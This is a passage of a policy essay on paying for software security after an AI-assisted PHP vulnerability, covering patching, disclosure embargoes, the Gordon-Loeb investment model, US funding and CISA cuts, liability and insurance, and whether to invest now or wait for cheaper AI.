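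Taking services offline in October did clearer harm. Their operators accepted a few hours or days of certain disruption to avoid a possible break-in. Given what they knew on 21 October, with a patch due that afternoon, this was reasonable for a site people could do without until evening. It would make less sense for a hospital's booking system, and no organisation could do it every week.

### Installing patches faster

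Automatic updates are the simplest way to shorten the delay, since nobody has to learn that a fix exists. Many small websites got the PHP patch this way because their hosting companies installed it, though the owners still had to wait for the host to act. An automatic update also reaches only the copies of a program that the update's supplier manages. Dmytro (2026), in *PHP2Shell on Legacy Linux*, warns that updating PHP on a server does not update a copy inside another product. An owner may patch every website and still overlook a firewall that contains its own copy of PHP.

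A faulty automatic update can also break every machine at once. Suppliers can limit that damage through staged release, sending the patch to a few machines first and continuing only if they keep working. But attackers can get a copy of the patch as soon as the first machines receive it. If a supplier updates 1% of machines immediately, a total of 10% after a day and the rest after three days, attackers can spend the second day studying the fix while 90% of machines lack it. For a flaw like PHP2Shell, the stages would have to last hours, which leaves little time to notice less obvious failures.

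Firewall rules can protect a site while its owner tests the patch. A web firewall inspects each request before it reaches the site and blocks those that resemble a known attack. Cloudflare's rules were in place almost eleven hours before the PHP patch and covered even its free customers, but Fastly's customers had to switch on its rule themselves (Fastly, *Added virtual patch for CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619*, 2026). Attackers soon changed their requests to get past the rules, and Cloudflare calls its protection temporary, according to DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı*. The rules also don't help sites without such a firewall.

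Upgrading from an old version of PHP to a supported one can break a website's add-ons, so the hosting company that published *php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026) patched the old versions its customers were already using. Others relied on volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý, whom Sundararajan credits with patches for older releases. Dmytro found free patched packages for PHP versions as old as 5.6, but using them means trusting an outside supplier with the server.

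More of this work would protect many machines that will not upgrade soon. But it also makes it easier to stay on old software, and someone has to write and test another patch for each extra version. The number of unsupported machines will soon grow again, because PHP 8.2 stops receiving security fixes on 31 December 2026.

### Keeping a patch secret until its release

Firewall companies and distributors could prepare for PHP2Shell only because PHP's developers told them about it in advance. But the more people know a secret, the more likely it is to leak. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 people and about 63% with 100. If only 20 were told, however, more users would have to wait for their patch after the flaw became public.

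The rules for keeping such secrets are also informal. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that private reports on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, have no field for an embargo or disclosure date, so the maintainer and the reporter must agree on the timing themselves. Attaching an embargo date to every private report and advance copy might have stopped the consultant, who says he did not know about the embargo, but not Chainguard, which knew the date and released its software anyway. Distributors that break an embargo could lose early access to future patches, though their customers would also wait longer for them.

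A shorter embargo would leave less time for leaks and for attackers to find the same flaw. PHP2Shell stayed under embargo for ten weeks after Calif's report, and Wiz found its own route to the flaw within the first two weeks. Amazon concludes that coordinated disclosure has to become faster, and Sundararajan also wants the rules revisited. But PHP's developers needed much of the ten weeks to repair the core of the language without breaking the websites that depend on it, and a stricter deadline could have produced a worse patch.

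On 23 October they disclosed a related but less urgent flaw that affected only unusual setups. They named a setting that blocked it and left the fix for the regular release on 19 November. Administrators avoided another emergency, but those who missed the warning were exposed for almost four weeks to a flaw that attackers could read about.

The longest delay came before any embargo. PHP's developers first saw signs of the flaw in 2024 but did not repair it then. If they had, most servers that install updates would have had the fix well before AI helped anyone turn the flaw into an attack, though servers that never update would still have been vulnerable. The developers are changing their procedures so that difficult problems reach the Foundation's leaders sooner.

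## Who would pay without public money?

The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, though many companies that rely on PHP could easily pay for more. Whether governments need to pay instead depends on how much companies would spend on security anyway.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, which sells protection for AI-written code, thinks the private sector is already doing well at sorting and repairing newly found flaws. "There's no need for the government to step in here," he told Cybersecurity Dive. Private efforts include Lightwell, run by IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and Chainguard's Athena. Software companies have also fixed thousands of flaws in their own products since the newest models arrived. But these companies were protecting their own sales, and security often benefits people who pay nothing for it.

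### What a firm has reason to spend

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland worked out how much a firm should spend to protect itself. Let v be the chance of a break-in if the firm spends nothing and L the loss a break-in would cause, so the firm's expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the chance to S(z), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should choose the z that minimizes its expected total cost, S(z)L + z.

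Suppose a firm's expected loss is $1 million and every $100,000 of spending halves the remaining risk. The first $100,000 saves $500,000, the second saves $250,000 and the third saves $125,000. A fourth would save only $62,500, so the firm should not spend it. If the firm can spend any amount, rather than steps of $100,000, the best amount is about $280,000, or 28% of the expected loss.

When each halving of the risk costs the same amount, as it does here, S(z) = v·e^(−az), where a larger a means that security is cheaper. The best amount to spend is z = ln(avL)/a. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = avL. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x = e. In the example, this happens if halving the risk costs about $255,000. If it costs more than about $693,000, even the first dollar spent reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, so the firm should spend nothing.

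Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% ceiling for this kind of curve and one other. In 2006, Jan Willemson and Kjell Hausken separately showed that it does not hold for every kind of protection. For example, a firm should buy a $900,000 replacement if that is the only way to remove an expected loss of $1 million. A firm rarely knows v, L or the shape of the curve, so the model is better for comparing incentives than for setting a budget.

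Suppose a firm expects to lose $1 million and its customers $4 million, the same ratio that Crosignani and colleagues found after NotPetya. The ceiling on the firm's security spending is $0.37 million, but it would be $1.84 million if the firm had to count all $5 million. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model to include such outside losses in 2015.

The fivefold gap between the ceilings can exaggerate how much a firm underspends. If every $100,000 still halves the risk, counting customers' losses nearly doubles the best amount to spend, from about $280,000 to $510,000. But the missing $230,000 would prevent about $580,000 of further losses, four-fifths of which would fall on customers.

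The shortfall is worse for shared code. The volunteer who maintains the hypothetical image library loses almost nothing when an attacker uses it to break into a hospital, so by this reasoning the volunteer should spend nothing. Suppose a $50,000 review of the library would save 1,000 companies $500 each, or $500,000 in total. No single company has reason to pay $50,000 to save $500, and each would prefer that another paid.

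### The money available

The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026, including purchases by governments. Most of that money protects the buyer's own systems, and much less goes to code that everyone shares. The sums below can't simply be added together because they cover different years and some overlap.

| Who pays | Amount | Kind of money | Main purpose |
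|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations worldwide, 2026 | About $240 billion | Purchases (forecast) | Buyers' own security |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits for using its models | Scanning by partners and other participants |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | $4 million | Committed donations | Open-source security organisations |
| Technology companies, 2022 | $30 million | Pledges | A $150 million plan for open-source security |
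| AI and technology companies, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Grants | Open-source security, through the Linux Foundation |
| Craig Newmark, philanthropist, 2024 | $100 million | Pledge | American cybersecurity, including infrastructure |
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, to late 2024 | Over €23 million | Public contracts | About 60 open-source projects |
| EU's Digital Europe Programme, 2021–2027 | About €1.6 billion | Planned public spending | Cybersecurity tools, skills and centres |
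| US civilian agencies, fiscal 2027 | $12.2 billion | Budget request | Cybersecurity across government |

The American figure comes from GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026). It is about $227 million less than the 2026 level, according to longform.social.

Anthropic's credits are worth 25 times its donations, but they can pay only for use of its models. They are worth as much as the whole budget of the Great Refactor, most of which would pay for staff. Credits help a company that already has engineers to act on the results, but a volunteer who needs a month off work to repair a library needs cash.

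Maintainers had yet to patch 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. Bradley and Sastry assumed that each fix costs $3,000, so patching them all would cost about $13 million. That is more than three times Anthropic's donations but less than the world spends on security in an hour. Money alone would not clear the backlog quickly, because few people know each project well enough to repair it.

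The Sovereign Tech Agency addresses this by contracting maintainers for specific work. It also funded an outside audit of PHP, probably the one that produced the first hint of PHP2Shell in 2024. If so, public money helped reveal the problem two years before anyone fixed it. A funder who pays to find flaws should therefore also set aside money to fix them.

Chaver considers critical infrastructure relatively well funded, and the totals support her view. But it is hard to tell from them how much of the money reaches rural hospitals or small water companies.

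### Gold Eagle

The main American response to the new models, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds coordination but little money. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, the order invites AI developers to give the government their most capable cyber models 30 days before anyone else, and to help choose which defenders get early access. It rules out compulsory approval of new models. Agencies must also make AI security tools available to states and infrastructure operators, and the White House budget office must look for grants that could help pay for them.

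The order also directed the Treasury to create a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to whoever can fix the flaws. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it would use the government's "existing authorities and resources".

As ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains, Gold Eagle screens reports that people make with AI. Qualifying reports become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, then works with the makers of the affected software.

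Removing duplicate reports would save maintainers time, especially when several companies scan the same code with similar models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports before they reached maintainers and sent the fixes to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thinks government has an important role in telling users which patches matter and what to do. Government could also publicise patches for versions that their makers no longer support, which many PHP users needed in October.

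Moussouris and Lorenc both doubt that Gold Eagle can handle the volume. Moussouris says the Carnegie Mellon team lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. Lorenc expects most people to keep reporting flaws directly to maintainers. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target, because thieves could steal flaws from many projects in one break-in.

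Gold Eagle also has no power to order repairs, only to coordinate them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that Trump's AI order balances innovation and safety well.

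Critics also ask why the Treasury leads the work when CISA has the relationships with researchers and software makers. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, answered that the biggest threats from AI involve financial gain. That is a reasonable argument for including the Treasury, and large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but it is a weaker argument for putting the Treasury in charge of a system that also has to serve water plants.

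The most serious objection is that more reports do not create more people to act on them. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026) quotes Moussouris on this point and concludes that organisations with good security programmes will gain little. It expects a separate CISA directive to matter more, because the directive requires federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. A hospital is not a federal agency, so it has no such deadline and no federal staff to help meet one.

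Companies also want legal protection before they share information with the government. A 2015 law provides it, but National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that the protection would expire on 30 September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a temporary spending package moved the date to 11 December. A company deciding in November whether to join Gold Eagle could therefore count on only a few weeks of protection.

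### The cuts at CISA

CISA advises hospitals and utilities that cannot afford security experts. The administration has asked Congress to cut CISA's budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but reports of the cut range from about $360 million to $707 million. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) explains most of the difference. The administration wants to end about $700 million of programmes, but transfers and other adjustments reduce the net cut to the smaller figure.

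CISA's budget justification, as the professional association AFCEA quotes it, requests $2.49 billion, a net reduction of more than $385 million, or about 13%, with 867 fewer positions. CISA's existing work would lose more than that, because the $2.5 billion for CISA in DHS's *Homeland Security Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Overview* also has to cover programmes from an office that counters weapons of mass destruction, including BioWatch, which looks for biological attacks.

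Another weakness of the comparison is that the administration measured the cut against an extension of earlier funding, not against what Congress finally approved for 2026. It did so because it released its request on 3 April, 27 days before Congress finished the 2026 homeland security budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the request would end CISA's work on election security and chemical plants, reduce its network of local security advisers and cut training for infrastructure operators. A rural hospital would notice the cuts to advisers and training most, since it may otherwise get security advice only from vendors.

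CISA had about 3,732 funded positions in 2025 but never filled all of them, and roughly 1,000 employees, nearly a third of the workforce, left in the first months of Trump's second term. That would leave somewhat more than 2,000 people, fewer than the proposed 2,865 positions, so CISA could hire even with a smaller budget.

CISA has filled more than 200 important roles and expects over 400 more people in the coming months, according to a White House announcement reported in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In June, Mullin had said the agency probably needed about 600 more employees. New staff will take time to replace the experience of those who left, including nearly all of CISA's senior officials.

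Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead CISA, would not promise to ask for more money. "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," he told senators on 19 November, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. He said he would first study the gaps and come back to ask for funds if he needed them. Senator Elissa Slotkin replied that the budget cuts would affect the programmes that warn states and utilities. She said CISA had spotted a threat to water systems in July and briefed officials in Michigan and elsewhere. Nine Michigan systems kept their water safe after attacks that summer. Nobody has shown that this was because of the briefings, but briefings cost very little compared with a long outage.

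### What Congress has done

Congress has resisted such cuts before. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting more than 1,000 positions and nearly $500 million from CISA, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Longform.social reports that Congress softened many of the cybersecurity cuts proposed that year.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its own 2027 bill in June. Representative Ed Case, who voted against it, said it would cut CISA by roughly 10%, according to Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill, cites cuts to cybersecurity* (2026). In *Amodei Remarks at FY27 Homeland Security Bill Subcommittee Markup*, Representative Mark Amodei defended the bill, saying it would remove duplicate contracts and positions while investing in staff and programmes that reduce cyber threats.

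On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five more draft bills, but the one that funds CISA was not among them. The drafts would have the Treasury brief lawmakers on the danger of AI models exploiting zero-days at banks, but would keep the department's cybersecurity account at $59 million, the same as in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

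As of 20 November, negotiators were deadlocked and the government's temporary funding was due to end on 11 December, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. Senator Patty Murray wants another temporary extension so that the new majority can settle the 2027 budget. CISA may not know what it can spend until well into the year.

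It seems easier to request money after a failure than to prevent one. After November's nationwide halt to flights, the transport secretary asked for $50.1 billion to overhaul air traffic control, about 20 times CISA's proposed annual budget. Members of both parties want to know what caused the halt before they approve the money.

### Making others pay

Governments can also change who bears the cost of insecure software. They can make sellers liable for harm, buy only from careful suppliers, or set legal minimum standards, as the EU has done in its Cyber Resilience Act. Insurers can reward careful customers without any new law. These measures would affect a volunteer, a software company and a small hospital very differently:

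| Measure | Unpaid maintainer | Software vendor | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | No change if the law exempts free software | Pays for some of the harm its flaws cause | May recover losses, if the law covers organisations and it can prove the cause |
| Procurement rules | More questions from vendors, perhaps some paid work | Must meet the standard or lose the sale | Safer products, if vendors sell everyone the same version |
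| Cyber Resilience Act | Exempt, and vendors must share fixes | Must supply updates and report attacks | Longer support for some new products, little help with old ones |
| Insurance | No direct change | Cheaper cover if its security is good | Money after an attack, if it can afford the premium and meet the conditions |

Liability addresses the problem in the Gordon-Loeb example most directly. A vendor that had to repay its customers' full $4 million in losses would have the higher ceiling of $1.84 million. If customers could recover only a quarter of their losses, the vendor's ceiling would be $0.74 million. Recovery is difficult because an attack may involve a flaw in one company's library, another company's product and a customer who never installed the patch. A small vendor may also go bankrupt before it can pay.

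American software licences usually disclaim these losses. The Biden administration proposed limiting such disclaimers in 2023, but left office before the proposal became law. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, except free software that nobody supplies commercially. They let people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data. But a hospital cannot use them to recover its own costs, so much of the loss in an attack like NotPetya would still fall on the victims.

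Procurement is quicker, because a government can change what it buys without changing what everyone may sell. A vendor that improves its product for a large government customer will often sell the same version to a hospital, which could not have demanded the improvement itself. But procurement rules can turn into paperwork. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a requirement that federal suppliers attest to secure development practices, and left each agency to set its own conditions. Agencies can now ask for better evidence, but vendors may face a different standard at each one, and some agencies may ask for very little.

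The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by covering most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whoever buys them. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From December 2027, new products must have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

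The Act also helps the volunteer. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Some of the companies that use the image library could therefore start sending patches. But they don't have to pay the volunteer to review those patches, and fifty of them may send the same report.

The Act comes too late to help with the machines the hospital already owns. Most of the Act's duties do not apply to products sold before December 2027, and medical devices have separate rules. Manufacturers may also raise prices to pay for longer support. A rural hospital that cannot afford a new scanner would then keep its old one longer.

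Insurers have a more immediate influence because they can refuse to cover a hospital that lacks two-factor authentication or offline backups, the ordinary measures that sceptics recommend. An insurer also bears losses across thousands of customers, while each customer counts only its own, so the insurer has some reason to pay for repairs to a software library that many of them use.

But the same library can make the risk uninsurable. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the attacks are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If one flaw exposes all the hospitals at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Insurers respond to such risks by raising prices or excluding them. Merck's insurers refused to pay for its losses from the NotPetya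 attack, arguing that it was an act of war, and Merck had to fight them in court for years. Since 2023 the Lloyd's market in London has required its insurers to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. A hospital could therefore meet all of its insurer's conditions and still not be covered for such an attack.

These measures are most useful against vendors, which have money and can change their products. They do little for a maintainer who has no revenue or a hospital that cannot afford the required improvements, so public money is hardest to replace in those cases. But paying maintainers from taxes lets companies keep using free software without contributing. A government could reduce this problem by adding a dollar for each dollar that companies give. Matching would not work for the hospital, because no group of rich companies depends on it. The hospital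 would need a grant or publicly funded security staff shared with other hospitals.

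## Is it better to invest now or wait for cheaper AI?

A government that agrees to pay for a hospital's security staff or repairs to a software library still has to decide when to spend the money. One reason to wait is that AI keeps making some of this work cheaper. Lee reports in *PHP vulnerabilities* that the security company Wiz claims one researcher working with AI did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. Early work may also need to be repeated, because stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed. Ochem's seven-year-old proof stopped working with the newest tools even though the code was still correct.

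The case against waiting is that attacks continue in the meantime. A hospital that waits for a security fix to halve in price gains nothing if ransomware closes its wards first. Some steps also take a fixed time however cheap AI becomes, so starting them later delays their completion.

### The delay rule

A buyer should delay a programme for a year only if the cost saved exceeds the loss that acting now would prevent. If the programme costs C today, its price falls by a share s over the year, and acting now would prevent losses of B in that year, waiting pays only when

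s × C > B

Suppose a programme to repair shared software costs $100 million, and the cost halves each year. Waiting a year saves $50 million, so acting now is better if the programme would prevent more than $50 million of losses in that year. If attacks through this software cost $1 billion a year and the programme would prevent 4% of those losses, or $40 million, waiting is better.

Each further year of waiting saves less, because the price has already fallen. If the programme would prevent $10 million of losses a year, the totals are:

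| Years of waiting | Cost of the programme | Losses while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $50 million | $10 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $20 million | $45 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | $30 million | $42.5 million |
| 4 | $6.25 million | $40 million | $46.25 million |

The buyer should wait three years and then start, even though the price is still halving.

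Having to redo work strengthens the case for delay. If half of this year's work has to be repeated next year at next year's price, acting now costs another $25 million and is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $75 million of losses.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the programme would save a software company $12 million and its customers $48 million, acting now is better for the company and its customers combined, but the company alone would do better to wait.

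A buyer can apply the rule to each part of a programme separately. Suppose the whole programme would prevent $30 million of losses this year, half of them in the most exposed tenth of the software. Waiting to repair that tenth would save $5 million but allow $15 million of losses, so the buyer should repair it now. Waiting to repair the rest would save $45 million and allow the other $15 million of losses, so the rest can wait.

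### How much waiting really saves

The cost of a programme that mostly pays people will probably fall by less than half each year. In Bradley and Sastry's budget for the Great Refactor, AI use accounts for only $5 million of $98.15 million. If the price of AI halved in a year and nothing else changed, waiting that year would save $2.5 million. Waiting would save much more if better models could also do the work of the project's staff, who account for $69.9 million. The saving therefore depends mainly on how soon people can trust AI to check its own code translations.

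Bradley and Sastry expect the rewrite to save about $2 billion in attack damage and the cost of fixing flaws. If those savings were spread evenly over ten years, a year's delay would cost $200 million, far more than even halving the budget would save. If attackers exploit flaws at a tenth of the rate they assume, the total falls only to about $400 million, because each flaw still costs $3,000 to fix. A year's delay then costs about $40 million, and waiting is better if the budget halves. If AI gets cheaper but the other costs of the rewrite stay the same, acting now is better at either rate.

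Waiting for better AI can save little time, as the PHP flaws show. The developers postponed repairing them in 2024, and the repair still took ten weeks in 2026, despite two years of AI progress.

### Uncertainty about the pace of AI

Faster progress makes repairs cheaper, but it also makes attacks cheaper, so expecting fast progress is not enough reason to wait. The next table gives three invented forecasts for the $100 million programme:

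| AI progress over the year | Chance | Waiting saves | Acting now prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | $20 million | $10 million |
| Medium | 50% | $50 million | $40 million |
| Fast | 25% | $75 million | $200 million |

The buyer should act now because, averaged over all three forecasts, acting prevents about $73 million of losses while waiting saves about $49 million, even though waiting is better under the most likely forecast. The fast case changes the answer because waiting can save at most the programme's price, while losses can be much larger. NotPetya cost its known victims and their customers about $9 billion. A programme that cut the year's chance of such an attack by just over half a percentage point would prevent more than $50 million of expected losses.

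That reasoning is easy to abuse, because nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point and supporters of almost any security project could claim one. A buyer should at least ask whether the project would stop the kind of attack used to justify it. For example, repairing open-source libraries would not have stopped NotPetya, which got in through a backdoor in accounting software.

Waiting would show which forecast was right, but if it was the fast one, the buyer would find out by suffering the losses. Repairing a small part first is a safer way to learn, because it shows what the work costs and how much of it people still have to do.

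### What cheaper AI can and can't shorten

In the examples so far, protection begins as soon as the buyer pays. If a project takes three years, starting a year late leaves the buyer unprotected in the fourth year, when attackers may be far more capable than today. B should then be the loss in that fourth year.

Advances in AI can also make up for a late start. If a translation takes two years with today's models but six months with next year's, a buyer who waits a year to start will finish six months sooner. Waiting would still delay an inspection by a year if AI cannot shorten it.

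Past projects give some idea of which measures belong in which group:

| Measure | Time it has taken | How far better AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 11 days for Bun, instead of an estimated year for three engineers | Greatly |
| Writing proofs | Under two weeks for Fermat's Last Theorem, while people needed six years for another famous theorem | Greatly, once somebody has written the specification |
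| Repairing code that many programs depend on | Ten weeks for PHP | Partly, since people must agree on the change and test it |
| Approving a medical device | About four months on average is the US regulator's target for the commonest type of application | Little |
| Changing the security of AI chips | Years, according to the SL5 Task Force | Partly, since factories still have to make and test the chips |
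| Agreeing on new encryption standards | Eight years for the first set designed to resist quantum computers (2016–2024) | Partly |
| Making and applying a security law | Over five years for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, from proposal to full effect | Little |

Equipment inventories fall between the extremes. AI can search a company's network in hours, but it may not find a water tower with its own mobile connection until somebody visits the site.

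Many programmes mix both kinds of work, and the slow part can start first. The organisation behind a Great Refactor could choose its libraries, write tests, recruit maintainers and get the distributors' agreement this year, then leave most of the translation to later models. The organisation would still have the tests if AI improved less than expected, and if AI improved more, distributors would already have agreed to use the new code.

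### Danzig's argument for speed

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who sits on RAND's board, explained the argument of his 2025 paper on AI and cybersecurity, "The Fierce Urgency of Now", in an interview that July (ChinaTalk, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*). He thinks whoever uses a new model first gains a "significant but perishable" advantage, whether AI eventually favours attackers or defenders. A defender who uses it first can patch before an attacker is ready. A military, unlike a hospital, can also plant exploits in an opponent's systems to deter an attack.

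Danzig thinks officials excuse inaction by saying that artificial general intelligence will change everything anyway. He expects AI to improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, with no single moment when it solves the old problems. He compares the excuse to an argument he had in the Pentagon in the 1990s, when some officers wanted to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat instead of vaccinating troops against anthrax. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, told them such a vaccine was a fantasy.

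The comparison works as an argument against postponing all security work until a superintelligence can do it. It is a weaker argument against postponing a translation for a year, because AI is already making translation cheaper, while the officers had no prospect of a universal vaccine.

Danzig's case for investing now is stronger for people and institutions. US Cyber Command borrows many of its staff from the National Security Agency or from ordinary military careers for two or three years, then loses them. Special Operations Command avoided this problem because the armed services had already trained and promoted the specialists it needed. Danzig wants the government to build expertise and closer relationships with AI companies now, since both will be useful whatever the next models can do. Similarly, a hospital that learns this year how to check an AI's findings would still be able to use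 that skill with later models.

Teddy Collins, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, described a different mistake in the same interview. Officials told him that AI might speed up a well-defined process by 30% within 18 months, and he thought they were missing much larger changes. Danzig agreed. Buyers can make the same mistake by signing a five-year contract built around today's tools. Acting now under contracts that let them change tools each year is safer.

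### Holding on for 18 months

The PHP emergency prompted more specific forecasts. On 22 October 2026 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, urged security leaders to ask their boards for help, "not for ai, for the basics". According to HuffPost Greece, he added that "we need to hold on for ~18 months", which would be until about April 2028. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities* reports that he also advised organisations to block outside access to their most sensitive networks.

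Others gave different dates. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare expects many new tools that continuously search for flaws to appear in the next two years, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). In *The Hackening*, thezvi (2026) reports that many people at a small conference that month thought the internet would become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April that open Chinese models would match Mythos within a year and a half, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments expect China to have similar models in slightly less than a year, if it does not have them already.

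These forecasts are not independent, because the forecasters follow the same news and several work for companies that sell AI or cybersecurity. Clinton's post did not explain why defenders would be safer after 18 months rather than 12 or 36.

If he is right, though, a project that takes two years will finish after the period he fears. His forecast is a reason to hurry with backups, passwords and disconnection, which take days or months, but it gives little reason to rush a five-year rewrite. If the danger lasts much longer, slow projects become more valuable, and starting them early matters more.

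OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I no longer think we're gonna be able to just patch all the bugs," according to The News' *Sam Altman says AI is finding ‘Insane’ hardware-level bugs we never expected*. He told Stanford students that defenders would have to use AI for a new kind of defence. He also did not think OpenAI could responsibly release its best internal model until companies were better protected, according to Xataka's *Sam Altman*.

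At an Oracle event later that month, Altman agreed that people had to find and fix the flaws, but said it was too hard to patch them one by one across everything that software depends on. He wanted services that constantly watch traffic and stop attacks, as Rediff's *Why Sam Altman Says AI Security Is Top Priority* (2026) reports. He also told companies to put understanding AI's security threats ahead of using AI to become more productive, and admitted that this might be annoying advice from someone whose company was helping to create the problem. Critics cited by The News say his description of AI as too powerful to contain serves OpenAI's interests by shifting responsibility away from the developer.

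Altman's doubt could support either waiting or investing now. Someone might wait for the new shield because today's firewall rules gave PHP users only temporary protection. But if some flaws will always remain, measures that limit damage stay useful whatever the next model finds. For example, a relay that protects a pump does not need replacing when someone discovers another flaw in the pump's controller.

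### The Year 2000 repair

Computer owners faced a similar decision before the year 2000. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so a program might mistake 2000 for 1900 and miscalculate a payment or stop working. In the late 1990s, companies and governments checked and repaired an enormous amount of old code. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300–600 billion, and the US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion. Little went wrong when 2000 arrived.

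Lee compares the Year 2000 work with the PHP repair, because a successful repair can look like a false alarm. The Australian economist John Quiggin was more sceptical of the work. He pointed out that countries and small organisations that had prepared little also had few serious problems, and he thought that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever failed. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries and organisations relied less on old custom software and benefited from repairs that software makers had already made.

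Both sides may be partly right. A bank could not safely wait to see whether the date change would damage its accounts, but a shop could tolerate a wrong date on a receipt. The PHP case is similarly unclear, because attackers did limited known damage even though many servers stayed unpatched.

The Year 2000 problem was easier to plan for than AI-assisted attacks are. Everyone knew the date and the type of mistake, and no attacker was looking for the systems people had missed. Repairing a program after it fails is often acceptable when the failure is accidental, but much less so when an attacker has already copied patients' records, because no repair can make them secret again.

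### Spending that pays if transformative AI is far off

An organisation can avoid the argument about dates by leaving future AI out of the calculation. Suppose a dental practice has a 4% chance each year of losing $100,000 to ransomware. Backups and two-factor authentication that cost $1,500 a year and halve that chance would prevent an average of $2,000 in losses a year. If AI doubled the number of attacks, they would prevent $4,000. The practice should buy them under either forecast, so it has no reason to wait for a better forecast.

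Several other measures probably pass this test:

- A $50 relay can prevent an 18-month loss of a pump station, whether the attacker is an AI agent or a disgruntled former employee.
- An accurate inventory helps with routine maintenance as well as with the next Log4Shell.
- Writing new code in Rust has already reduced Google's review time and the number of changes it has to withdraw.
- Paying the maintainers of heavily used libraries gets known flaws fixed, including those that people found without AI.

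In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Galvin (2026) reports that the National Academies' experts have similar priorities and want better security practices, better software and faster responses to threats across society. thezvi similarly advises individuals to take cheap precautions as insurance without cancelling their plans.

The case for more specialised measures depends more on forecasts. Ladish guesses that protecting an AI developer against the most capable states would take about a third of its budget. That would be hard to justify if models stopped improving and open-weight versions soon matched them. But the chips and buildings needed for this protection would take years to prepare, so a developer that waited until the danger was obvious would probably be too late. It could pay for designs and tests now and postpone the larger spending until it had better evidence of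 what its models could do.
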